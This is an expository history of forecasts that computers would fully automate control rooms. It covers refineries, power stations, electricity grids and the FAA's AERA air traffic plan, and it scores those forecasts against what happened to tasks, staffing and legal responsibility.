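# The track record of forecasts about fully automated control rooms

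## What control-room operators do and how a forecast about them can be scored

A control room is where people monitor and steer a plant, a network or traffic. Refineries, power stations, nuclear plants, electricity grids and air traffic services have them, and most keep somebody on duty day and night. Since the 1950s, engineers, government agencies and equipment vendors have predicted that computers would take over these rooms. Some predicted that a machine would do a particular job, and others that there would be fewer operators or none. Checking these predictions requires knowing what operators do, much of which can be seen in a single shift.

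On 23 March 2005, the day board operator at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, arrived at 6:06 a.m. The operator worked at the control screens and had three process units to watch, one of which was starting up after a month of maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, recounts the day almost minute by minute in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

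At 9:51 a.m. the day crew resumed filling a 170-foot distillation tower that the night crew had partly filled. The valve that should have let liquid out at the bottom stayed shut, so liquid built up in the tower for more than three hours. The tower's level transmitter was faulty and covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the screen showed 7.9 feet and a falling level. Ten minutes later liquid overflowed into the pipework at the top and the relief valves opened. A worker cut the fuel to the furnace at 1:19:59 p.m., and five seconds later the escaped vapour exploded. Everyone killed was in or around trailers that BP had placed too close to the unit.

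### The operator's tasks

Automatic controls already do most of the routine regulation, which means holding levels, flows, temperatures and pressures where they should be. *Process Controls*, a US Department of Energy training handbook for staff at nuclear facilities, explains that there are too many readings for anyone to make every correction by hand. That leaves the operator to monitor, which is more active work than the quiet wait for an alarm that outsiders tend to picture. The human-factors researcher Mumaw and three colleagues observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants during normal running, according to the abstract of a talk at the Krasnow Institute of George Mason University. For a follow-up at a more automated plant, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, the researchers watched eleven operators for about 88 hours. They found that the operators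 actively managed their own workload to stay within what they could handle.

Operators and their supervisors also plan what to start, when, and with which equipment out of order. At Texas City, the crew had reported that the level transmitter was faulty before the startup, but supervisors decided that the schedule left too little time to repair it. Operators also diagnose problems, working out what the plant is doing when the instruments are incomplete or wrong. When the tower's pressure spiked, the board operator noticed that a drum alarm had not sounded and concluded, reasonably given what was on the screen, that leftover gas was the cause. The operator then kept trying to relieve the pressure.

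An emergency on the electricity grid can develop too quickly for operators to respond by hand, as happened when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. In the preceding half hour, operators had time to think as they dealt with two episodes of power swings. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) describes how control rooms damped the swings by cutting exports to France, coupling lines in southern Spain and changing how a direct-current link ran. Those steps also raised the voltage. From 12:32:57, generators disconnected in a cascade, and 27 seconds later the whole system was down. Spanish operators switch their shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage, by hand. About 58% of that capacity was connected at 12:32, and the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association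 of European grid operators, concluded that there was no time to connect the rest. The automatic defences were fast enough, but they failed because they disconnect customers to correct a falling frequency, which does not lower a voltage that is too high.

Operators took hours to restore the supply. They used hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. By 10 p.m. they had 421 of Spain's 680 substations working again, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*, and by morning more than 99% of supply was back.

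Operators do much of this work with other people. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, manages the link with France under a procedure that it and its French counterpart keep updating (Red Eléctrica, 2025). At Texas City, the night and day crews passed on critical information poorly, BP had no rule for what a handover should contain, and at mid-morning crew members misunderstood one another about where to send the feed.

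Someone must also be accountable for the plant. *DOE-STD-1061-93* (1993), a Department of Energy guide to training shift supervisors, makes the supervisor responsible for the safety of the facility and its personnel during their shift. At US commercial reactors, this duty requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to NRC training slides, the unit supervisor must hold a senior reactor operator's licence and gives the orders in an emergency, while the operator at the controls must stay in the controls area and monitor the plant continuously. The Department of Energy tells its trainees that automatic control systems do not relieve them of responsibility, and that they must be able to take over by hand if one fails.

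### The feedback loop

The Department of Energy handbook explains automatic control using a water tank. In this example, with made-up numbers, the tank has a floor area of one square metre, and water enters through a supply valve and leaves at the same rate, 10 litres a second. An operator has chosen a target level of 2 metres, which engineers call the setpoint. Then someone opens a tap downstream, and the outflow rises to 12 litres a second. If nothing responds, the level drops 2 millimetres every second and the tank runs dry in about 17 minutes.

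A controller prevents this by repeating four steps. The transmitter measures the level. The controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, computes how far to open the supply valve, and corrects the flow. Suppose it computes with this rule, with flow in litres per second and level in millimetres:

inflow = 10 + 0.1 × (2,000 − level)

Once the level has fallen 10 millimetres, the valve lets in 11 litres a second and the level falls half as fast as it did at first. At 20 millimetres below the setpoint, the inflow reaches 12 litres a second, equal to the outflow, and the level stops falling. It settles very close to 1.98 metres within about half a minute. Most controllers add a second term, which grows for as long as an error persists and so brings the level back up to the setpoint. This is called feedback because the result of each action affects the next one.

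The tower at Texas City had a loop of this kind. In automatic mode, it would have adjusted the bottom valve to hold a constant level. That would probably have prevented the accident if the setpoint had been anywhere near the middle of the range, because even the false reading was high enough to make the controller open the valve. But the controller took its measurement from the same faulty transmitter, and none of the four steps checks whether a measurement is true. The handbook's definition of automatic control assumes that the process stays within its normal range.

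Three further terms describe how work is divided between an operator and a computer placed above such loops. Suppose the computer calculates that the tank should stand at 2.2 metres tonight because a delivery is late. In decision support, it displays the figure and the operator accepts, changes or rejects it. In closed-loop control, it enters the new setpoint itself without anyone's approval. (Engineers also use "closed loop" for the simple tank controller, which likewise moves the valve without approval.) In supervisory control, a person sets the goals, watches the automation and steps in when needed. Most modern control rooms combine all three. *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (International Atomic Energy Agency [IAEA], 1992) adds sequence control, in which a machine carries out the ordered steps of a startup or shutdown.

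### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers still use a scale that came out of work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank examined how to divide the work between a person on the surface and a computer. The table paraphrases the scale's ten levels as they appear in the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998).

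| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
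| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Levels 2 to 5 are decision support. From level 6 upward, nobody has to approve the action, so control is closed-loop. The National Research Council warned against treating the numbers as a measurement and said the right level depends on how uncertain the task is. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable consequences, so a machine can do it. The council wanted lower levels of automation for instructions to pilots, which are riskier because the pilot may misunderstand or be unable to comply.

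A single number also doesn't show which part of a job has been automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argued that automation changes human work and does not merely replace it. They split a job into four stages, each of which can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. At Texas City, the first and last stages were well automated, since instruments acquired the information and the control system could move the valve on command. A person made the decisions. Analysis was the weak stage. The CSB found that the display did not adequately show operators the imbalance between flow in and flow out, which a computer could have found by subtraction.

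### What forecasts run together

A forecast that a control room "will be automated" can mean that a machine will perform some task, that the operators will work from somewhere else, or that there will be no operators. These events can happen in any combination.

The National Research Council counted as automation any device that takes over, partly or fully, a function that a person used to perform. It noted that some of the public take the word to mean job losses. But automating a task need not eliminate the job, as nuclear plants show. The IAEA reported in 1992 that in almost all cases fully automatic equipment handles the emergency action that protects the plant's safety limits, such as shutting down the reactor. This is arguably the gravest task in the plant, yet the IAEA still expected the operator to stay on as a "situation manager" for whatever the designers had not foreseen. Automation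 can even make the operator's remaining work harder, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the "ironies of automation".

Remote operation can be mistaken for full automation. Many hydroelectric stations have nobody on site, but a person in a dispatch centre watches several of them at once. A control room is fully automated only if its system handles both normal and abnormal conditions with nobody on duty anywhere to decide or intervene.

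A task forecast predicts that a machine will perform a particular operator task, and a staffing forecast predicts that fewer operators, or none, will be needed. Evidence for either is weak evidence for the other. Staffing can fall without a machine taking over the work, so an analyst who looks only at headcount might mistake staff cuts for progress in automation. At Texas City, for example, BP cut the central training department from 28 people to eight and did not add the extra board operator that a staffing assessment had recommended for every startup of the unit. The CSB partly blamed cost-cutting for the state of safety at the refinery.

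### Four questions

Four questions keep these claims apart.

1. **Was the named task automated?** The machine must do the task in real operation, at the level of automation that the forecaster promised. A trial does not count, and neither does a system that gives advice when the forecast promised control.
2. **Was it in service by the stated year?** A forecast without a year cannot fail here, and that is a defect in the forecast. The IAEA's expectation in 1992 that automation would expand "in the coming period" is of this kind.
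3. **Did staffing fall as predicted?** The comparison is with the forecaster's own figure. Operators who moved to another building still count.
4. **Did legal responsibility move away from a person on duty?** This deserves an answer even where the forecaster was silent about it, because a rule that somebody must be on duty can keep a person in the room after the machine has learned the job.

Each question can be answered yes, partly or no. If a forecaster made no prediction about dates or staffing, the score should record that instead of a miss.

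In a hypothetical example, a vendor forecasts in 1990 that by 2000 its computer will start up a refinery's distillation unit without human approval of each step, and that one operator per shift will replace the current four. In 2000 the computer is still on trial and three operators work each shift. The computer enters regular service in 2003 and starts up the unit as the vendor described. In 2005 the company moves its operators, now two per shift, to a building ten kilometres away, where a shift supervisor authorises every startup and is responsible for it.

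The vendor's forecast was right about the task but wrong about the date, by three years. It was partly right about staffing, which had fallen by the stated year, but to three people instead of the promised one. It was wrong about responsibility, which stayed with a supervisor on duty. The move in 2005 changes none of these scores, although a photograph of the dark, empty old control room would look like proof that the vendor had been right about everything. The vendor could truthfully advertise that its computer starts the unit, and the operators' union could correctly reply that two people still sit at the screens.

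## Refineries and power stations run by computer, 1959 to the 1980s

In January 1959 Phister, the director of engineering at a Los Angeles computer vendor, published *How To Plan Computer Control*. Phister expected that "in ten years or so" a modern refinery or chemical plant would have a computer on every process unit, provided that computer control lived up to its promise. A larger computer might set objectives for the others based on prices, stocks and orders. Phister still expected a team of operators to monitor several units from a common control room, watching for trouble and ready to take over.

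Engineers had hoped for such computers since the late 1940s. *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control* (Stout and Williams, 1995) explains that the concept was fairly well established by the early 1950s, but could not be put into practice until there were small, reliable and fairly cheap machines and companies determined to sell them. Phister's employer, Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge Products, had such a machine, the RW-300.

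### Port Arthur and the RW-300

In 1959, Texaco and Ramo-Wooldridge achieved closed-loop control of a polymerisation unit at Port Arthur, Texas, with an RW-300 computer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control*. A polymerisation unit joins small molecules in refinery gases into heavier ones that can go into petrol.

In the systems that Phister's company was installing at the time, the computer did not work the valves. It sent setpoints to conventional pneumatic controllers, which run on air pressure, and these went on correcting the fast disturbances as before. At intervals of anywhere from two minutes to an hour, the computer read the instruments and solved a set of equations. The first one was:

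profit = value of products − cost of raw materials − operating costs that vary with how the plant runs

Other equations set limits, for instance that the pressure in a reactor must stay below 500 pounds per square inch. The hardest equations to derive related the product's characteristics to everything that affects them, including uncontrollable factors such as the weather and the composition of the raw material. The computer put the current values of these factors into the equations and looked for the setpoints that gave the most profit within the limits.

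A computer that only gave advice could have solved the same equations, but Phister argued that it would usually be too slow, because conditions in a plant change several times a day and sometimes every minute. The alternative, a printed table of instructions for every combination of conditions, would have been too cumbersome for operators to use. Even so, under Phister's plan, a newly installed computer would only print recommended settings for the first days or weeks, and the operators would examine them and make the adjustments. Once the operators trusted the machine, engineers would connect its outputs to the controllers one at a time.

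Phister still wanted at least one operator available at all times to supervise the computer, change alarm limits when necessary, and take over when the machine failed, which might happen every couple of months or so. During a failure, auxiliary devices would hold the setpoints at their last values. Because failures would be infrequent, operators would need regular drills to keep up their ability to run the plant without the computer. A vendor was already describing one of Bainbridge's ironies of automation when hardly any plant had a control computer.

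The Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* mentions higher operating efficiency and lower spending on replacement catalyst as results, but gives no figures. Port Arthur is therefore good evidence that closed-loop control by computer was possible in 1959, but not of how much it was worth. Phister had warned customers that the benefits might be hard to measure, because they were small in percentage terms and nobody could know how the plant would have run without the computer.

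The price also limited which processes could use a computer. A system cost $200,000 to $300,000, including engineering and changes to the instruments. Phister's rule of thumb was that it had to pay for itself within two years. The value a process added to its raw materials in a year, multiplied by the largest improvement one could expect, therefore had to be at least half the system's price. For a $250,000 system and a hoped-for improvement of 5%, the process had to add at least $2.5 million of value a year, which many small units did not.

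Later machines worked on the same principle. In *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), an engineer remembers walking into a paper-mill control room run by an IBM 1800 and feeling "a bit spooked" because the controller knobs were turning by themselves as the computer changed the setpoints.

### Direct digital control

In 1962, the British chemical company ICI removed the individual temperature and pressure controllers at a soda ash plant and had a computer do their work, which engineers called direct digital control. Monsanto did the same at an ethylene distillation plant in Louisiana. The Computer History Museum counts the two companies as the first to do this.

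Smith (1970), in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes*, set out the arithmetic. The computer samples each measurement at fixed intervals and calculates how far to move the valve. In the most common form, which leaves out a third term that is difficult to tune, the rule is:

change in valve = K × (error now − previous error) + K × (T ÷ Tᵢ) × error now

Here K sets how strongly the controller reacts, T is the time between samples, and Tᵢ sets how quickly the controller corrects a persistent error. The water tank from the Department of Energy handbook is again the example, with made-up settings of K = 0.1, T = 5 seconds and Tᵢ = 50 seconds. If the level is 8 millimetres below the setpoint at one sample and 10 millimetres below it at the next, the computer adds 0.1 × 2 plus 0.1 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.3 litres a second, to the inflow. If the level then stays there, the first term drops to zero,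 but the second adds another 0.1 litres a second at every sample until the level starts to rise.

A computer does the calculation so quickly that it can serve many loops in turn. Smith's rule of thumb was to sample flows every second, pressures every five seconds and temperatures every twenty. One machine could therefore replace a wall of controllers, and by some early estimates it would pay for itself with as few as fifty loops.

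Programming the computers took far more effort than anyone had expected. Operators also had to be able to run the plant if the computer failed, so in many cases engineers installed a complete analog control system as a backup, which wiped out the expected saving. At their first workshop, future users of direct digital control had asked for a computer that worked 99.95% of the time, which allows about four hours of downtime a year, including repairs. If the machine failed every couple of months, as Phister had expected of the RW-300, technicians would have had about three-quarters of an hour each time to find and fix the fault. According to *Industrial Process Control* (1963), aerospace controls were not usually suitable for factories, because they had to survive the few critical minutes of a launch, while factories needed controls that could run constantly for years.

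In 1970 most control computers still adjusted the setpoints of separate controllers, as at Port Arthur, and directly controlled a few especially attractive loops. Smith thought that only control methods analog hardware could not perform could justify extending direct control. One such method, feedforward control, measures a disturbance and corrects for it before it upsets the process. Setpoint control also faced a legal complication, because Hughes Aircraft held a patent on using a digital computer to give an analog controller its setpoint. Computer manufacturers were negotiating licences.

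These reasons for the disappointment were mostly about money and reliability. Nobody had shown that a computer could not hold a temperature. The plant did not need a person for that task, so direct digital control would have replaced one kind of machine with another and could have succeeded completely without removing any operators.

### Push-button power stations

Vendors promised more to electricity companies. Starting a steam power station means bringing a boiler, a turbine and dozens of pumps, fans and valves into service in the right order. In 1961 this usually took one operator in the control room, another who walked the plant, and other staff. *Computer Control and Monitoring for Electric Power Systems*, Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge's sales brochure for the RW-300, called manual operation of large plants costly and undependable and offered a fully automatic start at the push of a button.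 The computer would start the auxiliary systems, light and warm the boiler, bring the turbine up to speed, connect the generator to the grid and load it.

In 1961 two engineers at Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer that sold a competing computer called the Prodac, gave more detail in the company's magazine, Westinghouse Engineer. Skooglund and Squires broke the start-up into 28 operations. The computer would open the drain valves, test the emergency systems, purge the boiler and light the burners. It would then bring the turbine up to 325 revolutions a minute and later to 3,600, synchronise the generator, and raise the output in stages. Going from a slowly turning turbine to about 10% load could take from half an hour to several hours, depending on the state of the plant. A typical station needed about 1,200 analog inputs, most of them temperatures, and 600 on-off outputs.

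The programmers also had to foresee what could go wrong at each point. One routine checked only the purity of the hydrogen inside the generator. It compared the reading with limits that depended on whether a certain oil pump was running, checked how fast the purity had changed in ten minutes, and raised one of several alarms. In one branch, a purity under 85% made the computer shut down the whole unit. Such checks across a power station added up to a program of 50,000 to 100,000 words of memory, and writing an instruction cost substantially more than the memory to hold it.

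Skooglund and Squires described six stages of power-plant control, from separate local panels to a computer that performs every operator function during start-up and shutdown. At the fifth stage, the computer provides decision support by telling the operator what to do next. At the time, most plants were at the second stage, a single control room supplemented by a roving operator, and American utilities had bought nine control computers for steam plants.

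Little Gypsy, a gas-fired station on the Mississippi upriver from New Orleans, has the best-known claim to full automation. Energy Monitor lists the station as commissioned in March 1961, with a first unit of 247.7 megawatts. *Louisiana Power Gypsy Power*, a page about the site by the law firm Nemeroff Law, describes it as the world's first fully automated generating unit. A law firm is a weak authority on engineering history, and "fully automated" could mean anything from an automatic start-up to an empty control room.

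Louisiana Power & Light, which owned Little Gypsy, had recently put a computer into its Sterlington station. *The Operational Information System and Automation of Sterlington Steam Electric Station* (Reine, 1960) describes a system that scanned, stored and displayed operating data, so much of the "automation" was record-keeping. More tellingly, six months after Little Gypsy opened, Skooglund and Squires still placed the steam station without operators in the future, although they mentioned unattended hydroelectric and gas-turbine plants. Whatever Little Gypsy's computer did, people in the business evidently did not think the station had done away with its operators.

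The two engineers' own forecast was that eventually "steam generating plants with no on-shift operators will evolve." Maintenance and supervisory staff would come in by day, and the plant would run unattended at night. A master computer at the utility's dispatching office would decide which stations to run and signal their computers to start and stop. They named no year, and wrote that even the next five years were difficult to predict. They thought the steam plant was "only larger and more complex" than the kinds of plant that already ran unattended.

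That extra complexity mattered because a plant with nobody in it needs sensors for everything an operator would notice. In the same issue of Westinghouse Engineer, two colleagues, Harris and Harder, warned that sensors could become an obstacle. Power stations, for example, lacked a satisfactory flame detector, and it is hard to leave a boiler unattended without a dependable way to tell whether the fire is lit. Phister (1957), in *Fitting the Digital Computer Into Process Control*, had been more hopeful, suggesting that engineers might use indirect methods for variables they could not measure. This was sometimes possible. Westinghouse was working on a steelmaking process in which the computer calculated the temperature of the molten metal because no instrument could measure it continuously, but Harris and Harder admitted that a proper sensor would be better.

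Utilities also had trouble working out what an automated station was worth. Everyone agreed that operators made mistakes under stress, such as tripping the wrong circuit breaker, but few plants had records of how often this happened or what it cost. Skooglund and Squires listed fuel savings and better reliability ahead of reduced staffing as benefits. A utility could therefore buy the computer for fuel savings and reliability without changing its shift roster.

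### From one large computer to many small ones

When one computer runs every control loop in a plant, its failure affects them all. Engineers reduced this risk with distributed control systems, in which many small computers each run part of the plant and communicate with screens in a central control room. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1979) described refineries as moving toward such systems as small computers became available.

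Nearly twenty years after Phister's forecast, the Bureau also found that about a quarter of American refineries used digital computers for any purpose. Open-loop control, in which the computer monitored the instruments and alerted the operator when something needed changing, was the most common kind. Closed-loop control was becoming more common in the newest installations. The Bureau expected practically all future refineries to have at least one control computer, which still fell short of one on every unit.

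That quarter of refineries had more than two-thirds of the country's refining capacity, so on average each was about six times the size of a refinery without a computer. We would expect this pattern if cost was the main obstacle. A computer cost much the same whether it controlled a large stream of oil or a small one, and Phister's rule of thumb would have favored the large one. Distrust of computers alone would not explain so strong a link with size, though it could also have slowed adoption.

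Replacing old instruments took decades. In 1982, 23 years after Port Arthur, Texaco began to convert its Los Angeles refinery from pneumatic and separate electronic instruments to distributed digital control. It started with the delayed coking unit, which turns heavy residues into lighter products and coke, because that unit had the poorest control in the refinery, according to *Delayed coking unit*. Power stations were no quicker. In *Justification of Distribution Process Control*, Dick made the economic case for converting Public Service Indiana's large Gibson station from an analog benchboard, a desk-like panel of controls and gauges, and cited a July 1988 company letter about the upgrade.

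Some plants took longer still. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Texas alphaolefins plant switches to DCS* describes how BP Amoco replaced the pneumatic controls at the front end of a chemical process in Texas around 2000. The staff discovered only then that some valves did not open or close fully and that somebody had bypassed some of the relays years before. The alarm panels did not always work either, so operators had not always learned of problems. A forecaster who thought only about computers would have missed these faults, which matter because a computer that commands a sticking valve does not get the result it calculated.

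Optimisation, which Phister had put at the centre of the idea, ran into a different difficulty. Smith wrote in 1970 that plants seldom had a mathematical model ready, and that building one typically took several engineers a year or more, along with plant tests and laboratory work. This could easily amount to a quarter of the project's cost. Plants also respond differently at different levels of output and change as they age, so a model needs upkeep. The effort was worthwhile where throughput was high or conditions changed often, and Smith took the number of repeat orders as perhaps the best sign that customers were satisfied. But Smith thought that for most processes the financial gain was too small to justify a more ambitious method, which continuously optimises a plant while its conditions are changing.

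### The number of operators

Refineries came to need far fewer people. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a refinery that processed 100,000 barrels a day employed almost 1,000 people in the 1950s. After modernisation, the same plant employed about 700 in the late 1970s, and a new one ran with 300 to 350 over three shifts.

Much of this reduction had causes other than the computer. Refineries had begun to hire outside firms for maintenance, and those firms' workers did not appear on the refineries' payrolls. According to the Bureau, a refinery might once have had two maintenance workers for every operator, and now had one for every two operators. At a plant that kept all 200 of its operators, this change would cut the maintenance staff from 400 to 100 and the total for the two groups from 600 to 300.

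An average refinery needed three operators and a maintenance worker to handle a unit of 100,000 barrels a day. Some refineries managed with two "running operators", who did both the operating and the repairs, but the Bureau attributed this reduction to combining jobs. Better instruments also saved labour. One technician in a modern plant could replace three or four technicians or operators in a plant where people still took samples and wrote down readings by hand. Since refineries usually installed such instruments before the computer or along with it, the Bureau could not easily separate the effects of the instruments from those of the computer.

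The timing also suggests that the computer was not the main cause. Output per hour of work in refining grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1967, when control computers were new, and by only 3.0% a year over the next decade, as they spread. Employment fell to 145,000 in 1969 and then rose to about 160,000 in 1977, partly because companies opened many very small refineries and cleaner fuels needed more processing. The Bureau projected that the number of refinery operators would fall by only about 8% between 1970 and 1985.

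Computer control changed the work of the operators who stayed. Before, the operator of a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into petrol, adjusted the controllers by hand from a console. Afterwards, the computer ran much of the unit and kept the log, but the operator still controlled some of it by hand and could take over any part of the process in an emergency.

Operator employment fell more steeply later, at least in the chemical industry's main operating job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2004* lists 60,710 chemical plant and system operators in the United States. In May 2020, six decades after Port Arthur, the Bureau still counted 29,710, a drop of 51%. Plant closures and changes in how employers classify their staff could account for some of that, so the drop doesn't measure the change in operators per unit.

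### Scoring the forecasts

Phister's forecast was more accurate about staffing than about timing. Computers did take over adjusting setpoints, so the forecast about tasks was partly right. The forecast of a computer on every unit by about 1969 was far off, since three-quarters of refineries had none in the late 1970s. Even if "a modern refinery" meant only the newest plants, the Bureau was still describing closed-loop control there as increasing. Phister was right that operators would stay and that a few of them would watch several units from one room, as the board operator at Texas City was doing in 2005. Phister made no forecast about legal responsibility.

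The forecast of push-button start-up is harder to score. Westinghouse's 28 steps show that engineers knew how to program it, and utilities were buying the computers, but a brochure is evidence only that a product was for sale. We can't tell from Little Gypsy's reputation how many of the steps ran there without help, or for how long. The evidence supports at most a "partly" for the task, and the vendor gave no year or staffing figure to check.

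Of the three, only Skooglund and Squires made an actual forecast about staffing, and they gave no year, so it cannot be called late. It had not come true at Gibson by 1988, when the utility was still planning to replace a panel built for people to operate. They were wrong to treat the difference between a gas turbine and a steam station as one of size, because each additional boiler, pump and valve brought faults that somebody had to foresee, detect and write into the program.

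## The American plan to automate air traffic control by 2000

In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, committed to a plan for computers to take over the routine control of aircraft flying between airports by 2000. Skooglund and Squires, by contrast, did not say when steam stations would run without operators.

That work happens in about twenty control rooms called en route centres, which handle aircraft once they have left the area around an airport. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors. The controllers for a sector follow its aircraft on a radar screen, tell pilots by radio when to turn, climb or descend, and pass each aircraft on to the next sector. In the early 1980s, the centres' computers, which used technology from 1962, already processed flight plans, matched radar signals to particular aircraft and drew the picture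 on the screen. People still made all the control decisions, according to *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System*, a chapter of a 1982 assessment by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

### Forecasts of the 1970s

One early call for automation came from a cost study at RAND, an American research institute. In *Cost Comparisons of Advanced Air Traffic Management Systems*, Dreyfuss, Boren and colleagues (1973) compared three possible systems for the years 1980 to 2000: one built around satellites, one built around radar, and the FAA's own ten-year plan. They concluded that the country should introduce automated control "as soon as is technologically possible". They also found that the largest uncertainty in the costs was how much traffic each controller could handle, with or without automation, and this would determine whether automation paid for itself.

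By 1977 some people at the FAA thought the machines were good enough. Del Balzo (1977), in *Air Traffic Control in the Year 2000*, reviewed what the agency's experimental centre in Atlantic City had been testing and concluded that "technology is not the limiting factor". In preliminary tests, one device recognised spoken commands with 99.5% accuracy, at a speed equal to three or four keystrokes a second. Another device, for small airports without a control tower, combined a short-range radar, a small computer that assessed the traffic, and a synthetic voice that talked to pilots. It would record an arriving pilot saying the aircraft's call sign and play the recording back in its own messages.

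Both devices were still on trial, and Del Balzo did not mean that automation was about to happen. The FAA had yet to decide what it wanted controllers to do. Some experts believed that, before the end of the century, adding controllers would no longer increase capacity. But if a computer let each controller handle far more aircraft, the controller might be unable to cope with them all when the computer failed. The computer would then have to be failure-proof, and Del Balzo thought that no system ever completely was. Nobody knew how to keep a controller "involved and stimulated" while a machine did the work. Del Balzo expected change to come very slowly and to build on what was already in place, so the paper's forecast is much more cautious than its best-known sentence suggests.

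### How AERA would have controlled traffic

The FAA's plan was called AERA, originally short for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control. Engineers at MITRE, a non-profit corporation that works for government agencies, were writing technical papers about it by 1979. *The AERA Concept* (FAA, 1981), written by a team of experts, described the whole system.

The document is dated March 1981, so the FAA already wanted automation when American air traffic controllers went on strike a few months later and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. *Back To The Future*, Domogala's article for the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations, instead presents the project as launched after the strike to replace troublesome staff. The strike may well have made automation more attractive to the government.

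Flights from LaGuardia airport in New York to Washington illustrate the problem the FAA was trying to solve. The ideal altitude for jets on this route was 24,000 to 26,000 feet, but controllers used to keep them at 16,000 to 17,000 feet, partly because departures from nearby Kennedy airport might be climbing across the route higher up. The jets burned 7% to 8% more fuel as a result. Controllers later allowed 20,000 to 21,000 feet, which reduced the extra fuel to about 3%. According to traffic records, a conflict would have arisen only about 1% of the time, or 3% at busy periods. Controllers kept the airspace empty the rest of the time as well because they could not check every pair of aircraft quickly enough, and the FAA thought a computer could.

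The computer would start modelling each flight about thirty minutes before the aircraft entered the centre's airspace. It would use the flight plan, the wind forecast and the known performance of that type of aircraft to produce a chain of points, each with a position, an altitude and a time. From then on it would compare the radar track with the model and correct the model whenever the aircraft ran early or late.

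Next, the computer would check 10 to 30 minutes ahead for aircraft that might come too close together. It would use simple filters to discard pairs whose paths never met, or met at very different times, and then test the rest more precisely.

Suppose two jets are at the same altitude and must stay five nautical miles apart. One is flying north at 480 knots, 120 miles from the point where their paths cross. The other is flying east at 420 knots, 112 miles from that point. They will reach it after 15 and 16 minutes, and at their closest they will be 5.3 miles apart, which is just enough. But if wind makes the eastbound jet 10 knots faster than predicted, the gap shrinks to 3.4 miles.

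If it was uncertain whether two jets would lose their separation, AERA would wait and check again, because the prediction would improve as they came closer. It would declare a conflict at once only if a loss of separation was very likely. If there was no time for another check, it would treat any chance of a loss as a conflict. The FAA wanted the computer to find every potential conflict at least five minutes before the closest approach.

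To resolve a conflict, the computer would decide which aircraft had the right of way and then try a ranked list of manoeuvres for the other until one worked. In the example, it might plan a slight right turn so that the eastbound jet passed behind the northbound one. It would check that the new path created no further conflicts and store the instruction until the jet was due to turn. It would plan for congestion similarly, first slowing aircraft down, which used the least fuel, and making them circle only as a last resort.

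When the jet reached the turning point, the computer would check again for the conflict. If the conflict remained, the computer would send the instruction, known as a clearance, over a data link, a digital radio channel to the cockpit. For aircraft without the link, a synthetic voice would read the clearance out, and the pilot could acknowledge it by pressing a button. No controller would have to approve any of this, so it was closed-loop control. A separate program would monitor the radar tracks for dangers the planning had missed.

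The designers also had a partial answer to Del Balzo's question about failures. The computer would continually compute a backup clearance for every aircraft and store it at the radio and radar sites. If a whole centre failed, the sites would transmit these clearances automatically. Some aircraft would continue into a neighbouring centre's airspace, while others would circle, either where they were or at a safe place. Neighbouring centres would stop sending traffic in. Controllers at those centres, or at airport facilities below, would then guide out the circling aircraft, each of which should have at least 45 minutes of reserve fuel.

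A preliminary analysis suggested that about half the aircraft could fly out of the affected airspace, and that no more than 5% to 12% would have to fly far to find somewhere to circle. Controllers would therefore have less traffic to handle by the time they took over. This was essential, because a centre staffed for AERA would have too few people to handle normal traffic by the old methods. The FAA thought it could keep total failures to less than one per centre every twenty years, each lasting an hour at most. Across twenty centres, that still allowed almost one failure a year.

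RAND researchers were looking at ways to avoid depending on one central computer. *Distributed Intelligence for Air Fleet Control* (Steeb, Cammarata and colleagues, 1981) described six ways of dividing the work among several processors, including one in which each aircraft had its own. It listed reliability among the possible advantages.

### The controller's remaining work

The FAA described the future controller as the manager of AERA, who would control individual aircraft only in exceptional cases. Controllers would deal with emergencies, aerial refuelling, fuel dumping and parachute jumps. They would also negotiate with pilots who could not accept a clearance, and describe storms to pilots without weather displays. They could change the computer's plans. For example, a controller might tell it to resolve a conflict with a turn instead of a change of altitude, and leave it to calculate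 the turn. A controller could also switch off its conflict resolution for one aircraft and take full responsibility for keeping that aircraft clear of the others.

The plan's chapters described the controller's responsibility differently. In one, the FAA gave the controller in charge final responsibility for safe operations in the sector, within the limits of an assigned role. In another, controllers had no responsibility for routine separation until the system or a pilot alerted them to something unusual. A controller could therefore become responsible for a situation at its most difficult moment, without having followed what led up to it. The FAA considered whether people could effectively monitor a process in which they were not closely involved, and decided that this should not be a major problem because controllers would still review the traffic and resolve an occasional conflict.

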